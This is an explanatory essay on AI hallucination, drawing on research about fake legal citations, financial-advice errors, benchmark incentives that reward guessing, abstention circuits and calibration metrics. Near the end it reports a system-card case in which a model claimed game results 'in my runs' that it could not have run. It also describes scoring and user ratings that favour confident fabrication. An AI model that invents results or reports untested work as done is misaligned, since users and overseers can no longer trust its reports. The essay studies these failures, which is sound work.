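The database supplies only part of the numerator of an error rate, and nobody has a good figure for the denominator.

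Clio's *AI Hallucinations in Legal Filings* compares about 955 American cases with documented AI hallucinations to the roughly 40 million cases filed since January 2023, a rate of about one in 41,000. The comparison is flawed because the 40 million include cases in which nobody used AI, while the 955 include only errors that somebody caught. Clio, which sells software to law firms, acknowledges that the true number of errors is almost certainly higher.

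A better denominator would be the number of filings that people wrote with AI, which Stanford researchers tried to estimate for four state courts. Among the complaints (the documents that open lawsuits) they examined in Santa Clara County, California, the share with signs of AI-assisted drafting rose from almost zero in 2022 to more than a third in 2026, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses*. But they also found that a detector could flag anywhere from 10% to 98% of the same complaints, depending on its settings. They calibrated their estimate against filings that courts had already tied to AI, which makes it more reliable than a detector's raw output, but it still depends too much on the method used to support a precise error rate.

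The count of known cases is also incomplete. Belanger (2025) reports in *It's "frighteningly likely" many US courts will overlook AI errors, expert says* that a Georgia appeals court threw out an order in 2025 because the judge had sided with someone who had apparently relied on fake citations. The first judge missed the fakes, and without an appeal they might never have come to light. Charlotin told NPR (2025) that he suspected there were many more cases than he had found. He has since told Robert that there aren't that many, all things considered. Both remarks can be true if the cases are undercounted but still rare.

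The trend is also hard to interpret. Charlotin logged 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second and 376 in the third, then 117 in roughly the first eight weeks of the fourth. The last figure will probably grow as older decisions reach him. He attributes the decline largely to better models and tools. *Commit or Abstain?*, a paper from October 2026, says instead that the cases keep growing, which is true of the running total but not of the quarterly figures.

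Direct tests of the models give Charlotin's explanation only limited support. *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026) measured the percentage of citations that a series of GPT models invented, and found no consistent decline from one model to the next. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) found that GPT-5.1, from late 2025, invented citations more often than the best version of GPT-4o from mid-2024. Models released since then may be better, more people may now use tools that look cases up, or three years of embarrassing headlines may have taught lawyers to check. Any of these changes would reduce the count of court cases, but the count would also fall if judges stopped writing about the problem.

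### Tools that search real case law

The obvious remedy for invented cases is retrieval-augmented generation, in which a search system finds documents that seem relevant to the question and the language model writes its answer with those documents in its prompt. Legal research companies made strong claims for this method. LexisNexis advertised linked citations that were "100% hallucination-free", and Casetext said its product would answer from reliable sources or not at all.

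*Large Legal Fictions* (Dahl, Magesh and colleagues, 2024) reported early tests in which general-purpose models hallucinated on 58% to 82% of legal questions on average. Those models had no case law to consult and are now outdated.

*Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2025) then tested three commercial research tools. The researchers wrote or collected 202 questions and registered them publicly before the test, so that they couldn't pick the ones that made the tools look bad. Eighty were general research questions, including some from bar exam preparation. Another 70 depended on the law in a particular place or time, such as a rule that a later court had overturned. Thirty asked for simple facts, such as who wrote an opinion, and 22 contained a false premise that the tool should correct.

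They count more than invented cases as hallucinations, including any answer that contains a false statement or cites a source that does not support its claim. An accurate answer is correct and properly cited. The remaining category, incomplete, covers refusals, irrelevant answers, and correct answers with no citation for their key claims.

| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|
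| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | 17% |

Ask Practical Law AI is less safe than Lexis+ AI, although the two look similar in the last column. Excluding incomplete answers, about 21% of Lexis+ AI's answers were hallucinated, compared with 44% for Westlaw's tool and about 46% for Ask Practical Law AI. Ask Practical Law AI often gave incomplete answers because it drew on a much smaller library, a collection of practice guides. Its incomplete answers reflected missing material rather than an ability to recognize when it was likely to be wrong.

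The errors were often elementary. In one answer, Westlaw's tool wrote that the Nebraska Supreme Court had reversed the Supreme Court of the United States on a question of federal law, which no state court can do. In another, it gave the opposite of what the Supreme Court had decided. When asked about the notable opinions of Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who never existed, Lexis+ AI cited a real opinion by someone else, so checking whether the case exists would not catch the error.

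One safeguard may have made errors harder to spot. Magesh and colleagues noticed Westlaw's tool repeating rules from overturned cases without citing those cases. They suspect that the software added citations after writing the text and left out any case that Westlaw had flagged as bad law. If so, users saw the overturned rule without the flag that would have warned them about it.

The results need some discounting. GPT-4, which the study included for comparison, hallucinated more than the commercial tools did, but it had no library to search and was instructed not to hedge unless absolutely necessary. Both conditions made the comparison more favorable to the tools. The answers also all date from March to May 2024. Both vendors disputed the findings, and both have since released newer products, as LLRX's *“Hallucinations” by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) points out. Their case would be stronger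 if they had published tests of their own. Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw, refused three requests for access to its main research tool and granted access only after the first results came out.

Newer evidence is mixed. In October 2025, the testing company Vals AI found that both legal and general-purpose AI tools answered research questions at least as accurately as human lawyers, according to Legal Tech Monitor's *Vals AI’s Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025). This result is important because the older studies did not compare AI with lawyers, who also misread cases when working to a deadline.

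The newer tools still produce errors that reach judges. In United States v. Farris, decided in April 2026, a lawyer's staff had used CoCounsel, a Westlaw product, and the briefs cited real cases but included false quotations from them. *A Ceaseless Struggle* (Calvert, 2026) quotes the Fifth Circuit's remark that the problem now often takes the form of false quotations or misstatements of law. *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) describes research by the legal software company Harvey, which found that even the strongest models sometimes conceded points unnecessarily or relied on decisions that courts had set aside.

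### Money questions

Finance has no well-known equivalent of Charlotin's database. There are few documented cases of someone losing money because of a chatbot's unintended error, so most of the evidence comes from tests.

In November 2025 the British consumer group Which? published a test of six AI tools on 40 questions about money, law, health, consumer rights and travel. Overall scores ranged from 55% for Meta AI to 71% for Perplexity, with ChatGPT at 64%. The scores also reflect qualities such as clarity and usefulness, so a score of 71% does not mean 29% of the answers were wrong.

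In one of its money questions, Which? asked how to invest an annual ISA allowance of £25,000. An ISA is a British savings account whose returns are tax-free, and savers could pay in at most £20,000 a year. ChatGPT and Copilot both gave advice without correcting the figure, an error that could cost a saver money. The limit is easy to look up, but someone who already believes it is £25,000 has no reason to check, so the correction would probably have had to come from the model. A short correction would have served the saver better than a refusal.

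*FinanceBench* (2023), by Islam and colleagues, tested models on a financial analyst's work by asking about the published accounts of listed companies. GPT-4 Turbo with a retrieval system answered incorrectly or declined to answer 81% of a sample of 150 questions. Wrong answers are the greater risk, because an analyst may put one in a spreadsheet but will read the accounts if the model gives no answer. The *Finance Agent Benchmark* (2025), by Bigeard and colleagues, gave models search tools and 537 questions written by experts. The best model, OpenAI's o3, answered 46.8% correctly. Later models have done better, and both results are weak evidence about the strongest models of late 2026. A model that reads company accounts well also may not be able to tell a particular family whether to pay off its mortgage early.

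Regulators have mostly responded with warnings. In March 2025, the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) cautioned investors that publicly available AI tools can give wrong or outdated information and that no regulator supervises them as advisers. In the United States, the brokerage industry's self-regulator, FINRA, issued an alert with the Securities and Exchange Commission in January 2024. It dealt mainly with fraudsters who use AI as bait, but it also warned that AI-generated information might be inaccurate. In response to the Which? test, Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) said that people who act on a general-purpose chatbot's advice cannot turn to the ombudsman or the compensation scheme that cover regulated advice. These warnings show that regulators consider the risk plausible, but not how much money anyone has lost.

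### Why courts catch invented cases and savers miss bad advice

Few financial losses from chatbots have been documented, which could mean that chatbots rarely cause them or that people rarely notice them. Given the differences between law and finance, the second explanation is at least as likely.

| | Invented citation in court | Medical answer | Financial answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can the user check it? | Yes, by looking up the case | Often only with a clinician's help | Rules and limits, yes; forecasts, no |
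| How soon does an error show? | Often when the opponent replies | Hours to months | Sometimes years, sometimes never |
| Can it be undone? | Usually, by a correction or an appeal | Sometimes not | Seldom in full |
| Who bears the loss? | Lawyer, client, opponent and court | Mostly the patient | Mostly the saver |

An invented citation is among the easiest errors to expose because it contains a precise claim, that a certain court decided a certain case, which anyone can test against a public record. CourtListener, a free service, checks citations against a collection of more than 18 million. This only helps if someone does the checking, and the lawyers in Mata v. Avianca did not. Courts are unusual because someone besides the lawyer who filed the citation has a strong motive to check it.

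NYSBA's *Beyond the Mirage* describes a New York foreclosure appeal in which the borrower's opening brief cited six cases that did not exist. After the lender's lawyer found the fakes, the borrower's side blamed formatting errors and filed more, 23 in all. Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K* reports that a federal judge in New York ended a case because of false AI citations, then ordered the lawyer responsible to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had uncovered them.

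A saver has no opponent of this kind. Nobody else reads the conversation, and whoever sells the overpriced fund that the chatbot recommended is hardly going to complain. The results don't expose the mistake either, because luck swamps it. Suppose bad advice costs a saver one percentage point of return a year, and the savings otherwise stray from a sensible alternative by about five points a year in either direction. If the years are independent, the average gap after *n* years has a standard error of 5/√*n* points. For the one-point shortfall to stand out by two standard errors, the saver needs

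$$1 \ge 2\times\frac{5}{\sqrt{n}}, \quad\text{that is,}\quad n \ge 100 \text{ years}.$$

The loss is real all the same. At 5% a year, £10,000 grows to about £43,200 in 30 years, and at 4% to about £32,400. The saver ends up almost £11,000 poorer and may be quite pleased with the chatbot. (Someone who compares the fund's fees with a cheaper fund's could spot the problem on the first day, but that requires knowing that fees are the thing to compare.)

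Some financial errors are easier to notice. If someone pays too much into an ISA, the tax office may write to them, and someone given the wrong filing deadline will soon receive a penalty. Errors are harder to detect in matters of judgment, such as how much risk to take, because even a bad outcome doesn't prove that the advice was bad. Medical errors fall somewhere in between. The man who ate bromide for three months had no equivalent of an opposing lawyer to catch the mistake, but his symptoms eventually led him to a hospital that could measure what was wrong.

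Who bears the loss also affects which errors get recorded. A court can fine a lawyer, and it has its own reasons to do so. Judge Linda Kevins of New York warned that such errors waste the court's time and money as well as the other party's, according to AFP. A saver who loses money on a chatbot's advice bears the loss alone and may have no one to complain to, so the error may go unrecorded.

All this applies to cases that don't exist. Subtler legal errors are more like the saver's problem. Hicks describes what can catch each type of mistake. A free lookup can expose a fake citation, but it takes a careful reading to see that a real case doesn't support the argument. A needless concession is even harder to catch, because only a lawyer who knows both the client and the case is likely to notice it. Someone who used a chatbot because they couldn't afford a lawyer has nobody to notice it for them,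 and an opponent who does will gladly accept the concession.

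## Why language models answer when they do not know

A chatbot that invents a court case could have replied that it knew of none. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, explain in two steps why models so often answer anyway. Pretraining produces a model that makes false statements even if everything in its training text was true. Post-training could then teach the model to admit ignorance, but developers compare models on tests where a guess can only help. (Nature published the article in April 2026. It is the final version of the preprint that contained the birthday example. Three of its four authors work or have worked for OpenAI, which has an obvious interest in hallucination being fixable.)

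### Judging statements and producing them

Producing only true statements is at least as hard as telling true statements from false ones. This is roughly because a model that gave true statements high probability and false ones low probability could be used to tell them apart. Where true and false statements cannot be told apart, a model that fits its training text must sometimes produce false ones.

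Suppose that a finite set of plausible statements consists of valid statements, *V*, and errors, *E*, and that the training text comes from a probability distribution *p* that never produces an error. Pretraining yields a model with its own distribution, *q*. The model's error rate, err, is the probability that a statement drawn from *q* is in *E*.

Now set a judging task. Half the time the judge sees a valid statement drawn from *p*, and half the time an error picked at random, with every error equally likely. The model can serve as the judge. It accepts a statement if *q* gives that statement a probability above 1/|*E*|, where |*E*| is the number of errors, and otherwise rejects it. If *m* is the share of statements it misjudges, then

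$$\text{err} \;\ge\; 2m - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta.$$

Here δ is the gap between how often the model produces statements above the threshold and how often *p* does. The short proof deals with the two kinds of misjudgment separately.

- Errors that the judge accepts. Each one makes up 1/(2|*E*|) of the judging task, but the model generates it with a probability above 1/|*E*|. These errors therefore add at least twice as much to err as they add to *m*.
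- Valid statements that the judge rejects. Suppose they make up a share *b* of the training text, and so *b*/2 of the judging task. The model produces below-threshold statements about as often as *p* does, so with a probability of at least *b* − δ. Hardly any of that output can be valid, because there are only |*V*| valid statements and each has a probability of at most 1/|*E*|. The rest, at least *b* − δ − |*V*|/|*E*|, is false.

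Adding the two parts gives the bound. For birthdays the corrections are small. Each person has 364 wrong dates and only one right one, plus the valid reply "I don't know". After pretraining, δ should be small too. If the model gave the above-threshold statements too much probability in total, scaling them all down would fit the training text better, and pretraining is a search for exactly such improvements. (Post-training can spoil this match, which is a matter of calibration.)

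A model that always replies "I don't know" is consistent with the theorem even though it never errs. It fits its training text very poorly and its δ is close to 1, so the bound allows it an error rate of zero. The theorem allows for models that don't hallucinate, but on any subject where true and false statements look alike, it rules out producing one by fitting text.

### Facts that appear only once

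A judge can learn to reject "Greatings" because spelling follows patterns. Birthdays don't, so if a person's birthday never appears in the training text, the judge can do no better than chance. In that case *m* is 1/2 and the bound on the error rate is close to 1. The remaining problem is to estimate how much of what the model will talk about is missing from its training text, which can be done with an old statistical method called the Good–Turing estimate.

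Suppose a tiny training text contains ten birthday statements, five about Einstein, three about Marie Curie, and one each about two strangers. If one statement is hidden at random, there is a 2 in 10 chance that its birthday appears nowhere in the other nine. That figure, the share of statements whose fact appears exactly once, estimates the chance that the next birthday from the same source belongs to someone new. About 20% of the birthday statements from a model that matches its source would therefore be about people it has no information on, and 364 out of 365 of those dates would be wrong, giving an error rate of 19.9%.

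The two strangers matter because their number indicates how many other people the text left out. The model may well have memorised the two strangers' own birthdays and so answer correctly about them.

Ten statements are far too few for a guarantee, of course. Kalai and colleagues prove that if *s* is the share of once-seen facts among *N* training examples, then with at least 99% probability

$$\text{err} \;\ge\; s - \frac{2}{364} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta$$

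for birthdays. With *s* at 20% and δ at zero, a hundred million examples guarantee an error rate of at least 18.0%, a million guarantee only 7.7%, and ten guarantee nothing. In the article's supplement, Kalai and colleagues also construct a well-calibrated model whose error rate is about *s*, so nobody can prove a much higher floor. For the capitals of countries, which the training text repeats constantly, *s* is about zero and the bound is no constraint at all.

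Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the prediction by controlling how often each fact appeared in training. They trained very simple models, which choose each item based on the one before it, on 10,000 statements about films. As the share of once-seen facts rose from 0 to 100%, the hallucination rate rose from about 0 to about 50%. The hallucination rate rose only half as much as the share because calibration also worsened, which the theorem allows for. Miao and Kearns then deliberately worsened calibration by repeating as little as 5% of the training examples, which cut hallucination by up to 40%. They found the same general pattern in language models fine-tuned on biographies. These experiments were small, but they changed the supposed cause directly, and the hallucination rate changed as predicted.

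The minimum error rate set by facts seen only once in training can't explain every invented fact. Authors and publishers mention books and articles repeatedly, so few references should appear only once, yet models are notorious for making references up. Kalai and colleagues attribute this to the model itself, since a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does. The same explanation presumably applies to court decisions that later judges cite often.

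### Tests that reward guessing

Post-training could in principle remove these errors by teaching the model to abstain, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual way of scoring models rewards guessing instead. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". An answer with probability *p* of being right earns *p* points on average, while abstaining earns none, so even a one-in-365 guess at a birthday raises the expected score. They point out that a model that always guesses would therefore outscore one that has the same knowledge but admits uncertainty.

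"Why Language Models Hallucinate" reviewed ten influential benchmarks and found that only one, WildBench, gives any credit for expressing uncertainty. Even WildBench's marking guide could score "I don't know" below an answer that contains factual errors.

The fix is to charge for wrong answers. Choose a threshold *t*, and let a wrong answer cost *t*/(1 − *t*) points while abstaining still earns zero. Answering then pays only if

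$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t} > 0 \;\iff\; p(1-t) > (1-p)\,t \;\iff\; p > t.$$

With *t* = 0.75, a wrong answer loses 3 points. A model that is 80% likely to be right averages 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points by answering. At 70% it averages 0.7 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2, so it should abstain. This rule is the earlier condition for acting on an answer, *p* > *L*/(*G* + *L*), with the gain *G* set to one point and the loss *L* to the penalty. A penalty of 1 puts the threshold at 50%, and a penalty of 9 puts it at 90%.

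SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, shows how much the scoring matters. Kalai and colleagues first compared two OpenAI models using the company's own figures. For the Nature article they ran the comparison again, and then once more with an instruction that wrong answers cost nothing and the model should make its best guess. (The article calls the newer model GPT-5-mini.)

| Model and instruction | Right | Wrong | No answer |
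|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking-mini, OpenAI's figures | 22% | 26% | 52% |
| o4-mini, OpenAI's figures | 24% | 75% | 1% |
| GPT-5-mini, rerun | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini, rerun | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini, told to guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |
| o4-mini, told to guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |

On accuracy alone, o4-mini beats GPT-5-mini in the first two comparisons, despite giving about three times as many wrong answers. When both models are allowed to guess, GPT-5-mini has the higher accuracy. It answered about another 62% of the questions when guessing, but got only about another 6% right. Roughly one in ten of the new answers was correct, so abstaining had been the better choice.

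Neither model does well if errors are expensive. At a penalty of 3, OpenAI's figures work out at −56 points per 100 questions for gpt-5-thinking-mini and −201 for o4-mini, while a program that only ever printed "I don't know" would score zero. (This is a little harsh, since nobody had told the models about a penalty.)

Kalai and colleagues want tests to state the penalty in the question, an approach they call an open rubric. They tried this on SimpleQA with four models and a safeguard against hallucination. The model answers each question twice, then judges whether the answers agree. If they don't, the system replies "I don't know". Each cell below gives the average score without the safeguard, then with it.

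| Model | Accuracy, scoring not stated | No penalty, stated | Penalty of 1, stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

Adding the safeguard lowers a model's headline score under ordinary accuracy scoring but raises it under an open rubric. Stating the penalty also helped without the safeguard. At a penalty of 1, Grok 4 scored 0.02 when the question didn't mention the penalty and 0.22 when it did.

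The middle column is less impressive than it looks because it tests a different safeguard. Abstaining has no benefit when errors carry no penalty, so Kalai and colleagues used a safeguard that picks the better of the two answers, which unsurprisingly raises accuracy. They also did not retrain any models, so the experiment shows which scores would reward a more careful model, but not whether developers would respond. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the safeguard, even though the question stated the penalty for an error. They would have scored higher by abstaining every time.

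### What happens inside the model

Penalties can only help if something in the model separates what it knows from what it doesn't. *Incentives or Ontology?* (2025), a rebuttal of the OpenAI argument, doubts that models can make this distinction. It grants that incentives may make guesses rarer but argues that they cannot give a model an internal sense of truth. Research on models' internal workings suggests that this view is too pessimistic, but only somewhat.

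*Do I Know This Entity?* (2024) used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into simpler patterns, and found patterns that indicate whether the model recognises the person or thing in a question. Changing those patterns made a chat model refuse questions about entities it knew, or make up facts about ones it didn't. The patterns came from the base model, so chat training apparently made use of a mechanism that already existed.

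In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model's confidence affects its decision to answer. They turned SimpleQA questions into multiple choice and added an option to abstain. They recorded the internal activity of Google's Gemma 3 27B on 50 questions it answered correctly, 25 with high confidence and 25 with low confidence, and took the difference between the two averages. Then they added this difference to the model's activity, or subtracted it, while the model worked through 500 other questions. The model normally abstained on 28.2% of these. The strongest shift towards low confidence raised this to 66.5%, and the strongest shift towards high confidence cut it to 7.0%.

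So an internal confidence signal does control abstention, at least in this model, but it tracks correctness only weakly, which gives some support to the rebuttal. Gemma was right on 59.2% of the questions it answered when it abstained most and on 53.7% when it abstained least. The additional answers were therefore right about half the time, almost as often as the ones it gave when it abstained most. When Kumaran and colleagues tried to predict correctness directly from the model's internal activity, the best predictor ranked a right answer above a wrong one only 59% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

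The same experiments are relevant to open rubrics because Kumaran and colleagues also told models to answer only above a stated level of confidence. Models abstained more when the threshold was higher, but they seldom switched from abstaining to answering at the stated threshold. GPT-4o abstained half the time when its measured confidence was 80%, even though it had been told to answer above 46%. The wording that worked for GPT-4o had little effect on Gemma, which followed the instruction only after the researchers had tried 20 paraphrases.

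A model may also contain a usable signal and answer anyway. *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studied ten models from five families, with 3 to 14 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). It compared two scores just before the first word of a reply: the score of the most likely opening of an answer and that of the most likely opening of an abstention, such as "I don't know". The higher score correctly predicted whether the model would answer or abstain 97.6% of the time.

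This balance usually leaned further towards abstaining when a question had no answer, so the models were detecting the problem, but it still favoured answering on 27% of the unanswerable questions. Nguyen and colleagues switched components off, measured how the balance changed, and traced the decision to a small set of components, typically about 5% of the total. Those that favour answering tend to be in earlier layers, and those that favour abstaining tend to be in later layers, where they are often too weak to reverse the preference for answering that has already built up.

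They tested this by amplifying each group up to threefold. Amplifying the components that favour answering raised the rate of answers to unanswerable questions from 29.6% to 41.8%. Amplifying those that favour abstaining lowered it to 19.7%, but raised needless abstention from 32.0% to 41.5%. At extreme strengths, amplifying the answering components almost eliminated needless abstention, but amplifying the abstaining components never eliminated unsupported answers, even at a thousandfold.

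Removing the components that favour answering switched far more replies from abstaining to answering (31.7%) than the reverse (3.4%), the opposite of what their label would suggest. Nguyen and colleagues explain that these components also carry much of the distinction between answerable and unanswerable questions. That may be right, but it makes "favours answering" a loose description of what they do. The study also covers only questions with no available answer. It is unknown whether the same circuit is involved when a model gets an answerable question wrong, such as the date of Kalai's birthday.

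### Errors of reasoning

The theorem about judging and producing applies to any kind of error, including bad reasoning. Kalai and colleagues illustrate this with the trigram models of the 1980s, which predicted each word from the previous two. Such a model makes the same prediction after "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of", because it uses only the words "out of", but the first should continue with "her mind" and the second with "his mind". If both sentences are equally common, the model must be wrong at least half the time, however much text it was trained on. Modern models miscount letters for a similar reason, because they process text in chunks called tokens that usually span several letters.

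The theorem's coverage of reasoning problems is fairly limited. It links a model's errors to its failures in judging answers, but doesn't predict which reasoning problems the model will misjudge. Only the once-seen floor makes real predictions, and it applies to missing facts.

*Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Hu, Tong and colleagues, 2026) reports that models can make errors even when they are not missing a fact. Hu and colleagues wrote descriptions that fitted two similar scientists, added one detail that ruled one of them out, and asked models to choose. Across 2,925 questions and eight configurations of leading models, error rates ran from 2.5% to 37.2%. In many cases, a model that chose wrongly answered correctly when asked about the deciding fact alone. Hu and colleagues also tested everyday choices, similar to whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. Many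 models recommend walking, which leaves the car at home. On 500 such questions, Gemini made 18 mistakes, GPT 44, Claude 81 and DeepSeek 182.

Hu and colleagues blame associations that are too common in the training text, such as the one between short distances and walking. This is nearly the reverse of the once-seen floor, where the trouble is that a fact appears too rarely. (Their mathematical model doesn't add much, because it assumes that the prompt fails to shift the balance between the two candidates. The experiments have to carry the argument. They also wrote the questions as traps, so the error rates say little about ordinary use.)

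A penalty for wrong answers may do little to prevent mistakes like these. It deters a model from answering when its confidence is low, but a model that recommends walking to the car wash may be confident. Hu and colleagues made the models choose between two options, so we can't tell from their results how many would have abstained if allowed to.

### Users who prefer an answer

Besides benchmarks, user satisfaction is a source of pressure on models to answer when they lack a fact. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) showed 599 people in the United States 18 questions with replies from an AI system. Some replies were true, some were hallucinations and, for most participants, some were refusals. People rated the hallucinations as less accurate than the true answers, but were still more satisfied with them than with refusals. Satisfaction with bare refusals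 averaged about 1.2 on a scale from 1 to 5. A short explanation, such as that the system had found conflicting information, raised this to 1.9 when refusals were rare but made no significant difference when they were frequent. People also rated the system's other answers as no more accurate than those of a system that never refused.

Developers use ratings like these in post-training. If the raters resemble the study's participants, a model will receive a higher reward for a fabricated answer than for a bare "I'm unable to answer that question", regardless of how benchmarks score the two. The study probably overstates the problem for serious questions, because the participants hadn't chosen the questions and nothing depended on the answers. Someone about to take a pill has more reason to value a refusal.

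Xing adds, in an essay on ScienceAlert, that a quick guess costs less to compute than a slow check. The safeguard in the open-rubric experiment is a fair example, because it needs two answers and a judgment instead of one answer. Xing concludes that hallucinations will persist until the business incentives change.

That seems too strong. OpenAI followed o4-mini with a model that scored two points lower on SimpleQA and left half the questions unanswered, but made far fewer errors. Evidently a developer can accept a lower score, and perhaps some annoyed users, to reduce errors that much. Better benchmarks would make that choice easier, which is a good reason to adopt them even if they aren't sufficient.

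Stating the penalties for wrong answers in test questions would still leave the model to work out the stakes in ordinary use. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that users rarely state a confidence threshold, and a model could follow every stated penalty without recognising that a parent's question about a dose calls for more caution than a pub quiz question.

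## Calibration: whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that 80% of the answers it gives at 80% confidence are right. Applying the rule for acting on an answer, *p* > *L*/(*G* + *L*), requires a value for *p*, the probability that the answer is right, and in ordinary use the only estimate available is the model's confidence score. If the score is 95% but the true probability is 80%, a parent who needs 90% will measure out the dose even though the answer falls short of that threshold.

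A single answer can't show whether a model is calibrated, because it is simply right or wrong. Researchers therefore collect many answers, sort them into bins by confidence, and compare the average confidence in each bin with the share of right answers there. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap. Each bin *b* counts in proportion to its number of answers, *n<sub>b</sub>*, out of *N*:

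$$\text{ECE}=\sum_{b}\frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\text{accuracy}_b-\text{confidence}_b\bigr|$$

Suppose a model answers 100 questions about drug doses.

| Bin | Answers | Average confidence | Right | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 50 | 95% | 40 | 80% | 15 points |
| Middle | 30 | 70% | 18 | 60% | 10 points |
| Low | 20 | 40% | 10 | 50% | 10 points |

The ECE is 0.5 × 15 + 0.3 × 10 + 0.2 × 10 = 12.5 points. The model is overconfident in the high and middle bins and underconfident in the low one, and the absolute value in the formula stops these errors from cancelling. Without it, the result would be only 8.5 points, the difference between the average confidence of 76.5% and the accuracy of 68%. Errors can still cancel inside a bin, so wide bins can make a model look better calibrated than it is, while very narrow bins hold so few answers that chance variation can look like miscalibration.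 A variant called RMS calibration error, about 12.7 points here, gives large gaps more weight by squaring the gaps before averaging and then taking the square root.

### Calibration and discrimination

A model that assigns 70% confidence to every answer and is right 70% of the time has an ECE of zero, but its confidence score is useless for deciding which answers to withhold. The model lacks discrimination, the ability to give right answers higher confidence than wrong ones. The usual measure of discrimination is AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with a tie counting as half.

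The dose example has 68 right answers and 32 wrong ones, which make 2,176 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. The right answer has the higher confidence in 1,060 pairs, and the two tie in 716. Each tie counts as half, so the AUROC is (1,060 + 358)/2,176, or 0.65. The model that always gives 70% scores 0.5, which is no better than chance.

A model can also be badly calibrated but good at separating its right answers from its wrong ones. For example, a model might give 99% confidence whenever it is right and 98% whenever it is wrong. If it is right half the time, it is very overconfident, but its AUROC is a perfect 1. Anyone who noticed the pattern could avoid every error by withholding answers below 98.5%. A developer could also fix the calibration easily by measuring how often the model was right at each score and reporting that frequency instead. This wouldn't help the model that always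 gives 70%, because its right and wrong answers all get the same score.

Discrimination determines how well a system can pick out the answers to withhold, and calibration determines whether its confidence scores match its accuracy. A user deciding on a dose needs both. The best predictor of correctness that Kumaran and colleagues found inside Gemma had an AUROC of 0.59, which is lower than the made-up dose model's.

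### Where a confidence score comes from

The most direct source of a confidence score is the probabilities that the model already computes. On a multiple-choice question, the probability of the letter "B" can serve as the score for that answer. Free text is harder to score because the same answer can be worded in several ways. "3 July", "July 3rd" and "the third of July" split the probability of one date between them, so each wording looks less likely than the date itself. Longer answers also tend to score lower, because the probabilities of their tokens are multiplied together. Twenty tokens at 95% each come to 36%, even if the uncertainty is about phrasing rather than facts.

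Another option is to ask the model how confident it is, as a percentage. This works with any chatbot and takes almost no extra work, but the percentage is also generated text. A model may print "95%" because high percentages usually follow similar answers in its training text.

A third source is agreement between repeated answers. DeepSeek-V3's three different birthdays for Kalai were a strong hint that it didn't know the date. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting Hallucinations in Large Language Models Using Semantic Entropy*, turned this into a score. Their method samples several answers and puts two in the same group if each implies the other, so that different wordings of one date count as one answer. If *p<sub>k</sub>* is the share of probability in group *k*, the semantic entropy is

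$$H=-\sum_k p_k\ln p_k .$$

Semantic entropy is zero when ten answers all agree, 0.61 when they split seven to three, and 1.10 when three attempts give three different dates. Across 30 combinations of models and tasks, it had an average AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.69 for entropy that ignored meaning. It requires several answers instead of one, and it misses any error that the model repeats, such as recommending walking to the car wash ten times out of ten, because the entropy is then zero.

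Finally, researchers can look inside the model. A probe is a small classifier that they train on a model's internal activity, using questions whose answers they already know, to predict whether an answer is right. Newer tools put the internal activity into words. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes a coding session in which an early version of the model rewrote the computer opponent for a browser game. It then reported that the new opponent won decisively "in my runs", although it had no way to run code. The tool's description of the internal activity at that point was that the model was inventing an experiment. If the description is accurate, a usable warning existed inside the model while the text expressed no doubt at all. (That is one example, from transcripts that were mostly already under suspicion, and the tool's descriptions are themselves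 generated text.)

### What post-training does to calibration

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath et al., 2022) found that large base models were well calibrated on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions when the questions were suitably formatted. With training, models could also predict whether they knew an answer before giving one. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) compared GPT-4 before and after post-training on part of a standard multiple-choice exam. Its expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.7 percentage points before post-training and 7.4 after.

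Rewarding right answers is enough to cause this. Suppose the evidence favours answer A over answer B by 60% to 40%, and the model picks A with probability *q*. Its expected accuracy is

$$0.6\,q+0.4\,(1-q)=0.4+0.2\,q,$$

which is highest at *q* = 1. A calibrated base model has *q* = 0.6. Training that rewards only accuracy pushes *q* towards 1, so the model becomes more accurate while its probabilities stop measuring its uncertainty. (Post-training involves other rewards as well, and this simple case doesn't show how much of GPT-4's change came from accuracy.) The gap δ in the theorem about judging and producing statements may therefore be large in a finished chatbot.

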